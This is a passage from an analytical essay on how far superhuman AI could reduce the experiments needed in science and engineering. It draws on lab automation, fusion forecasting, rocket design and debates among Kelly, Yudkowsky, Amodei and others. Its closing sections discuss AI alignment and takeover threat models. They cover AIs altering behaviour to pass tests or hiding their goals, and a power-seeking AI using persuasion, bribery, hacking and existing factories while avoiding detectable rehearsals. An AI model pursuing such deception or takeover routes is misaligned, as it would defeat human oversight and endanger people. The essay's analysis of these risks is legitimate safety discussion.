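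| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without experimental data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used the first results |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | People added chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA template and cell extract, internet access, and a rival team's paper |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 3 |
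| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | People's criteria for good designs decided which plates to run |

The counts for the six rounds add up to about 28,000 mixtures, but Smith and colleagues report 29,527 for those rounds and 36,000 for the whole project. OpenAI's announcement gives 36,000 as the total for the six rounds.

The best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the rival team's reported $698, and produced 27 percent more protein per liter. Before GPT-5 received the rival team's paper, it had suggested several useful ingredients, including some that were important to that team's savings.

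People did more than the label "autonomous" suggests. They wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and changed some stock solutions after the first results varied too much between replicates. Performance rose most in round 3, after people had improved the DNA template and the cell extract and given GPT-5 new tools and the rival's paper. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from GPT-5's planning.

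The choice of mixtures seems to account for only part of the saving. The rival's mixture cost $1,676 a liter, and the new one cost about $1,283. By Smith and colleagues' figures, about five-sixths of that difference came from using less cell extract and DNA. The robots put the same amounts of both into every standard reaction, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose those amounts. The higher protein yield contributed about as much to the total saving as the cheaper mixture did, and GPT-5's recipes and the better extract may both have raised the yield.

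The experiment also didn't measure how many trials GPT-5 saved, because nobody ran the same search with a statistical method or human planners. The experiment's main advantage was parallel testing. A reaction usually took 20 hours, so running 28,000 of them one after another would have taken about 64 years. The robots ran thousands in each round, and the project needed only six rounds.

Rounds still took about a month on average, even though the reaction took less than a day. The last three rounds took two months in total, which suggests that much of the earlier time went to preparation and changes to the laboratory.

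Success with one protein also didn't carry over fully to others. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. The remaining proteins may need further rounds of experiments.

### Predicting fusion ignition

AI can also save trials by predicting which ones are worth running. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired its laser at a tiny diamond capsule of hydrogen fuel. The fuel released 3.15 million joules of fusion energy, compared with about 2.1 million in the laser light. This was the first time a laboratory had achieved ignition, which means releasing more energy than the laser delivers.

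*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that forecast the result. The model gave the shot a 74 percent chance of ignition, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. According to the summary of a talk at Imperial College London, the forecast made a week before the shot was about 50 percent, much higher than for any previous design. The two figures may come from different versions of the analysis.

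Simulations alone had been a poor guide to the energy needed for ignition. Before the National Ignition Facility opened, physicists predicted ignition with about 1 million joules of laser energy, but it didn't occur at that energy. By mid-2022 some estimates were too high. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) put the requirement at roughly 5 to 10 million joules, depending on the model, months before the facility achieved ignition with 2.1 million.

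The successful forecast came from simulations corrected with real results. Spears, in *Deep learning for physics*, describes training a neural network on simulations to capture the known physics, then adjusting it with experimental data. The adjustment also measures how uncertain each prediction is. *Deep learning model successfully predicted ignition in inertial confinement fusion experiment* (2025) reports that the experimental data for the ignition forecast came from shots in 2021 and 2022. The forecast therefore depended on earlier shots that had failed to reach ignition, including a near miss in August 2021 that released about 1.3 million joules, roughly 70 percent of the laser energy used.

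One correct forecast is also weak evidence of accuracy. An event with a 74 percent chance fails to happen about one time in four, so a single success can't show that 74 percent was a better forecast than 50 percent. The laboratory also still had to fire the laser to learn the result. A model like this saves shots only if physicists trust it enough to skip designs it rates as unlikely to succeed, and they would need its record over many shots to justify that trust.

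### Rocket engines designed by software

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, says its software, Noyron, can design a rocket engine that works on the first firing. Noyron uses engineering rules and physics that the company's founders, Josefine Lissner and Lin Kayser, wrote into it by hand, and is not a language model. It turns a few requirements, such as thrust and fuel type, into a shape for a 3D printer. Kayser told AM Chronicle that the company's first large engine "operated nominally on the first try."

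An outside journalist watched that test in England on 14 June 2024. TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* reports that the engine, which produced about 500 kilograms of thrust, fired for 3.5 seconds and then for 12. Engineers later took it apart and found no damage.

Before the "first try" firing, workers spent the morning cleaning out metal fragments and cutting fluid, which could have blocked the engine's cooling channels or caused an explosion. Engineers also pushed gas through the engine, and the pressure fell much more than the software had predicted. A second run was closer to the prediction, perhaps because the first had cleared the channels. LEAP 71 said it would change how Noyron designs the channels, so the gas test had exposed an error in the model before the engine fired.

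The University of Sheffield, which prepared the engine for testing, credits its own team's guidance and experience for the first-time success. The university was a partner in the project, so its account isn't independent either, but experienced people did check and prepare the hardware.

Fabbaloo's *Computational Engineering Breakthrough* reports that a second type of engine, called an aerospike, later passed four tests without a failure. LEAP 71 then designed, built and fired two larger methane engines in less than three weeks, according to *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines*. One ran steadily at its planned thrust. The other, an aerospike, reached its planned pressure but fired only once because of problems starting it.

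These results don't show how many firings the software saves, because nobody has published how often comparable engines designed by people work on their first firing. LEAP 71 says it still fired an engine about once every four weeks over 18 months, and Kayser says the tests provide data that engineers can get only from real hardware. One customer, The Exploration Company, will put every engine part it designs with Noyron through its normal tests, as 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines* reports.

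A 12-second firing also doesn't prove that an engine can fly. It doesn't show how well the engine would hold up over many long firings, and it doesn't measure the margin against unstable combustion, which the F-1's engineers tested by setting off small bombs inside the running engine. The F-1 was also more than 1,000 times as powerful as this engine, and its designers had found that injectors that worked in small engines could fail in large ones.

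Much work can remain after an engine's first test firings. The European Space Agency's Greta, another engine of the same size, ran for more than 40 seconds at a time and restarted repeatedly in 2025. But engineers began designing a flight version only in February 2026 and plan to test it at the end of 2027, according to ESA's *Greta rocket engine completes first test campaign*. The French company Sirius Space first fired its STAR-1 engine in 2026, at the site LEAP 71 had used. Its chief executive called this the start of the most demanding phase, and the company hopes to fly in 2028, according to Clubic's *Sirius Space allume pour la première fois son moteur STAR-1* (2026).

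Faster design may not shorten that phase much if test stands are scarce. Engineers at LEAP 71's first test told TCT Magazine that some engines took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a stand. With an 18-month wait, cutting development to two weeks would save less than a tenth of the total time.

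## Whether a superhuman AI could do with fewer experiments

A superhuman AI could save time on experiments by thinking faster between trials, learning more from each trial, or choosing better trials. It could be far better than people at one of these and barely better at another, though people discussing such an AI often treat them as one ability. It could also run more trials at once, but that takes enough robots and laboratories as well as intelligence.

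### Kelly's "thinkism" and Anissimov's reply

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without further experiments. In his 2008 post on The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold. It orders some from laboratories, and two days later they assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machines. Kelly replies that no intelligence could learn how cells age from the existing papers alone, because they don't contain enough data. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that although a simulation could run faster than a cell, checking it would still mean waiting for real cells.

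One step of the scenario has since largely come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of most proteins without a new experiment for each one. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, so it also supports Kelly's point that the data has to come from somewhere.

Kelly argues only that a superhuman AI wouldn't produce instant results. He expects it to speed up discovery significantly but doesn't say by how much. If the speed-up is tenfold, his conclusion that readers can relax doesn't follow.

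Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He argues that an AI could choose more useful experiments and run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel. He describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. Smaller experiments can also finish sooner. He suggests building networks of chemical reactions that imitate a cell's processes but run faster than the cell. As Kelly says, researchers would still have to check such an imitation against real cells, but perhaps one check would be enough for many later experiments.

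Anissimov also points out that a clever researcher can choose an easier goal. Repairing the damage of aging, for example, may take less knowledge than preventing it. If so, Kelly overestimated the number of experiments needed because he assumed a harder problem than necessary.

Anissimov claims that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn, though he offers these figures as illustrations rather than estimates. He supports the claim with inventions that people could have made much earlier. Ancient civilizations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight with passengers was in 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,000 years before anyone built a microscope. These examples show that people overlook possibilities in what they already have, but not how many prototypes a more intelligent inventor would have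 needed.

His other example is the Second World War, when he thinks innovation was three or four times as fast as before. He attributes this to more money, more scientists, harder work and closer contact between researchers. These changes also allowed more physical testing, as at Los Alamos, so we can't tell from the wartime record how much of the speedup came from better thinking.

Thinking faster alone has a limited effect. Anissimov imagines a mind that runs ten million times as fast as a human one. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the 120-week project in the earlier example to 102 weeks, and thinking ten million times as fast cuts it only to 100.

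### Learning more from each observation

In his short story *That Alien Message*, published on 22 May 2008, Yudkowsky argued that people waste most of their evidence. The story takes place on an Earth where people with Einstein's ability are a thousand times as common as on ours. Stars begin to flicker, sending about 4.2 million bits at one per second. The bits form a picture from another universe, and a second picture follows ten years later.

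From the first picture, scientists develop two main theories, one of which is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second picture supports that theory over its rival, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they already have, they also show gifted students only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224.

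Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was far from using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superhuman AI watching an apple fall through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its preferred theory.

The humans in the story have two advantages, because they both learn more from each picture and have ten years to think about it. At the end, they secretly work out how the senders' equivalent of proteins folds, order some from the senders' laboratories, and get working machines, apparently on the first attempt. This works because Yudkowsky made their simulations good enough, but whether real simulations would be is the point in dispute, and a story can't settle it.

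A computational physicist examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He accepts that the first few frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. But each later frame adds less, because it repeats most of what earlier frames showed. The frames also lack the facts needed to choose between theories of gravity. Two apples falling side by side move toward the ground but not visibly toward each other, which seems to count against the idea that all masses attract.

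The attraction between the apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton. Without air, each would move about a nanometer in ten seconds. (The physicist gives a smaller distance because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass.) He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force of the attraction. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a heavy lead ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out drafts. The evidence for general relativity came from astronomical measurements, including a change in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

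A commenter on the physicist's post replied that general relativity predicts almost the same force as Newton's theory when gravity is weak. Observing that force would therefore favor neither theory, and a superhuman mind might find relativity at least as simple.

Much of this disagreement is about the difference between thinking of a theory and having the evidence to choose it. Yudkowsky claims that the AI would think of relativity early, while the physicist mostly shows that it couldn't confirm the theory from the video. An engineer needs both the idea and the evidence. At Hanford, Wheeler suspected the right general kind of problem in advance, but physicists identified xenon as the cause only after the reactor had shut down.

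### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei thinks that more intelligence often helps little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force with no spare planes. He lists possible limits, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, for example by replacing an experiment on live animals with a laboratory test.

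For biology, he predicts that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace. He is very skeptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. His position is close to Kelly's, but it includes a guess at how much AI would speed up progress.

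Amodei bases the tenfold estimate partly on his observation that the same few scientists often make several of the most important discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. He also notes that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Both observations have other explanations. Successful scientists get more money and better laboratories, and biologists had to learn through experiments what CRISPR did in bacteria.

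Amodei expects drug development to need "a few tries," which fits his forecast of rapid progress. If that means three on average, a third of drug candidates would have to succeed, compared with about one in 13 recently and perhaps one in six on the best early figures for AI-designed drugs. He expects the rest of the improvement to come from drugs with much larger effects and from laboratory models that better predict results in people.

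He also thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in about two months instead of nine. Moderna's two doses and the wait for an immune response took six weeks, so a two-month trial would have left less than three weeks to count infections. Approval that soon would have required recruiting many more volunteers, deliberately infecting volunteers, or accepting weaker evidence.

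Other people think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the limits he describes. This is a fair reply to the claim that a delay can never be shortened, but it doesn't show that an AI would find a way quickly.

### Feedback from real use

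Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change most fields over decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Developers therefore need people to use a product to improve it, but people won't rely on it until it has improved. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

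Prospect, a British magazine, describes two kinds of evidence for this view. Self-driving cars kept meeting unusual situations that developers hadn't prepared for. AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have often failed in real hospitals. In both cases, earlier tests were poor predictors of performance because they left out some of the conditions of actual use.

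Rare situations do take a lot of experience to find. If one occurs once every million miles on average, a developer has to drive three million miles for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. One car that drives 12,000 miles a year would need 250 years, but 1,000 cars would need three months, and the developer could copy what one car learned to all the others. How long this takes therefore depends heavily on how many cars the public and regulators allow on the road. They are unlikely to allow 1,000 until a smaller number have driven safely, so the testing still has to happen in stages.

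*AI is not normal technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones, which doesn't challenge their estimate of speed. It also objects that surveys of how many adults use AI leave out much of its use by businesses, which suggests that adoption is already faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

A fairly general personal assistant that worked without special preparation would count directly against their view, because it would suggest that an AI can handle new situations without first practicing on them in real use. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his assessment if such an assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026.

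In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that this gives society time to respond. The argument is weaker for an AI that could cause serious harm while its developers were still testing it.

### Robots that build more robots

An AI might not need to reduce the number of experiments if it could run far more of them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if AI-controlled robots could build factories and more robots. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, and call it a rough research note.

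Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Workers might become twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and people who lose office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would give a 12-fold gain, which they round to about ten. Robots would then replace the workers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect a doubling to take about a year with plenty of AI to plan the work.

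The number of robots would grow faster as they became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Starting from a doubling time of one year, this gives the following results.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years until there are about 1,000 times as many robots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
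| 3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| Growth rate never doubles | 10.0 |

They think the amount of physical labor could eventually double in days or weeks. Their evidence is that fruit flies, which have brains and fairly complex behavior, can double their numbers in days. This shows that such fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could design a machine that copies itself that fast and also builds things people want. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and whether natural resources would limit it.

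A thousand times as many robots could run far more experiments in parallel. This helps most when researchers can list the candidates in advance, as in a search for a molecule that binds to a protein. More robots wouldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for 52 weeks, or reveal what to try next before the last result is in. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect that some technologies might not advance faster until robots have started to multiply, because research on them first needs physical equipment.

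The estimate of falling robot costs also depends on trials. Costs in other industries fell as companies made more of a product, partly because workers and engineers found and fixed problems. A superhuman AI might learn the same lessons from fewer robots, in which case growth would speed up sooner than the table shows. But self-building factories would be new systems with hundreds of interacting parts, and early ones might fail in ways that past cost data doesn't reflect.

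### Limits that no intelligence removes

Some facts can't be worked out from existing data. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. If two theories predict the same results for every experiment so far, a smarter physicist can judge which is simpler but can't know which is true. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had a similar gap in their knowledge of its fuel. With better reasoning they might have realized what to measure, but they would still have needed to measure it.

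Chaotic systems, such as the weather, set another limit, because small errors in them grow exponentially. The length of a useful forecast is roughly:

forecast time = doubling time of errors × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when its error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends it only to 40 days, however intelligent the forecaster is.

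Other calculations are too large to run. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each can require 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So a person or an AI could know a law exactly and still be unable to calculate its effects. The commenter who defended relativity notes that the equation for the force between quarks, the particles inside protons, is short and elegant, but nobody knows how to solve it in every case.

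Engineers can often avoid these limits because they usually need to know only that a system will stay within safe bounds, not exactly what it will do. The F-1 team couldn't predict every pressure wave in the engine, but it found an injector in which the waves died away. Chip designers rely on proofs for circuits with too many possible inputs to test.

These limits show that an AI would need some trials, but not how many. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky complains that people who learn that a quantity has a limit assume the limit is close to what they are used to. He does accept that one yes-or-no result can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. Finding the right design among 100 would take about seven tests if each could rule out half of those left, compared with an average of 50.5 if designs were tested one at a time.

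The etching game at Lam Research shows how loose such a limit can be. A random recipe had about one chance in 33,000 of meeting all the specifications. Each bit of information can at most double the chance of guessing right, so a player needs about 15 bits. A single experiment returned six measurements and a picture, which could easily contain more than 15 bits. In principle, a perfect player might succeed after one or two experiments, while the best engineer needed about 84. But a player could extract that much information from one result only if they already knew how the settings affect the hole, and learning that takes experiments too. The calculation doesn't rule out any number between two and 84.

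### Only one try at alignment

Yudkowsky also uses the history of engineering to argue that superhuman AI is dangerous. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he argues that people will have only one real try at aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI), that is, making it pursue the goals its makers intend, because a bad enough failure would kill everyone.

Some writers call this the "first critical try." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* as the first time AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Developers can survive failures in earlier tests on weaker AIs. In engineering terms, those are component tests, and the first full-system trial comes with the first AI able to take over.

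Yudkowsky's main example is Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought fuel and oxidizer had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry very well and had experience with earlier probes, but tests on Earth couldn't reproduce 11 months without gravity.

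He also describes how NASA lost Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Engineers had prepared for faults by making it possible to update the lander's software by radio, but such a system can't correct a mistake that disables it. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could reach the lander.

Yudkowsky chose these examples, and Viking 1 is an odd one because it succeeded on the first attempt. It landed and worked for six years, although NASA had planned for 90 days. The broader record is less bleak than his examples. Both American atomic bomb designs worked the first time, as did the Saturn V and slightly more than half of new rockets. But his conclusion doesn't require most first attempts to fail. Experienced American builders lost about one in ten early flights of new models, which would be a terrible risk if a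 failure killed everyone.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is much harder than sending a probe to Mars, because developers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space. An AI may also change its behavior to pass a test, which a rocket engine can't do. An AI that is too weak to take over has a reason to behave well, just as a dishonest person may repay ten dollars but steal a billion.

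The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and several others have replied that developers can learn a lot from failures in weaker AIs. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they can learn from these failures, but he doubts that they will learn enough. He also says he never proposed relying on theory alone. One commenter on his essay objects that this is a question of degree, which analogies with probes and wars can't answer. The disagreement is about how well tests on weaker AIs predict the behavior of stronger ones, which nobody can measure fully until a stronger one exists.

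### Can people need many tries and an AI few?

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people rarely get hard things right on the first try, and that a superhuman AI could develop powerful technology with few experiments. At first sight, they seem to accept the history of engineering only when it suits them.

Their best defense against the charge of contradiction is that the number of tries depends on who is trying and on what. In the etching game, experienced engineers spent about half as much as beginners to make the same progress. The tasks also differ, since people would have to predict a mind smarter than their own that might be hiding its goals, while the AI would work with materials and people, about which it would already have an enormous amount of data.

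The best reply is Yudkowsky's own example of Mars Observer, which by his account failed even though NASA knew all the relevant physics and thought hard about what could go wrong. If knowledge and care couldn't make up for a lack of testing in the right conditions, an AI building something new should expect similar surprises. An AI's first attempt to seize power would also be a full-system trial. If it failed, people might shut the AI down, so it might not get a second try either.

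Which side is right depends on how many past failures better reasoning could have prevented. Falcon 1's third flight failed because of leftover thrust that engineers could in principle have calculated, whereas Castle Bravo's designers lacked a measurement. A superhuman AI should avoid many more failures like Falcon 1's, but it could avoid those like Castle Bravo's only by running the missing experiment or leaving enough margin. The two beliefs are therefore consistent only if existing data covers most of what the AI needs to know for its plan.

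Some people believe the opposite, that an AI will need long series of experiments but developers will successfully align the first dangerous one. They also need to defend their view, by explaining why tests on weaker AIs would predict so well when tests in other fields often don't. One answer is to let AIs do most of the alignment research, which would help if those AIs need few trials. But people would then have to judge whether to trust the AIs' work.

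### Plans that need few inventions

An AI that sought power might avoid much of this problem by choosing a plan that relies on existing technology. Yudkowsky writes that good engineers succeed at risky projects mainly because they attempt only what should already work for well-understood reasons. He uses this to argue that people should not try to build superintelligence with current methods. A capable AI with the same judgment would prefer methods with a long record, such as persuading or paying people, breaking into computers and using existing factories.

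The number of trials that rockets, drugs and chip processes needed would then be weak evidence of how long the AI would need. The AI could also test some parts of a plan during ordinary work, for example by learning what persuades people.

Yudkowsky's third example shows that such a plan can work. In the 1930s France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border, and expected the Ardennes forest to slow any German attack there for at least three days. In May 1940 Germany attacked through the forest with tanks and aircraft it already had, and France fell. For Germany this was a first attempt that succeeded, though Yudkowsky presents it as a French failure at something with only one try. One side's failure in a war is usually the other's success, so wars can't show that first attempts generally fail.

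A plan made of familiar parts can still fail, because the parts can interact in unexpected ways and opponents can respond. The AI also couldn't rehearse openly, because a failed or suspicious test might alert people. Davidson and Hadshar think many routes to an AI takeover depend on the AI first controlling new physical infrastructure. Building it with known technology might take few experiments, but people would have time to notice.
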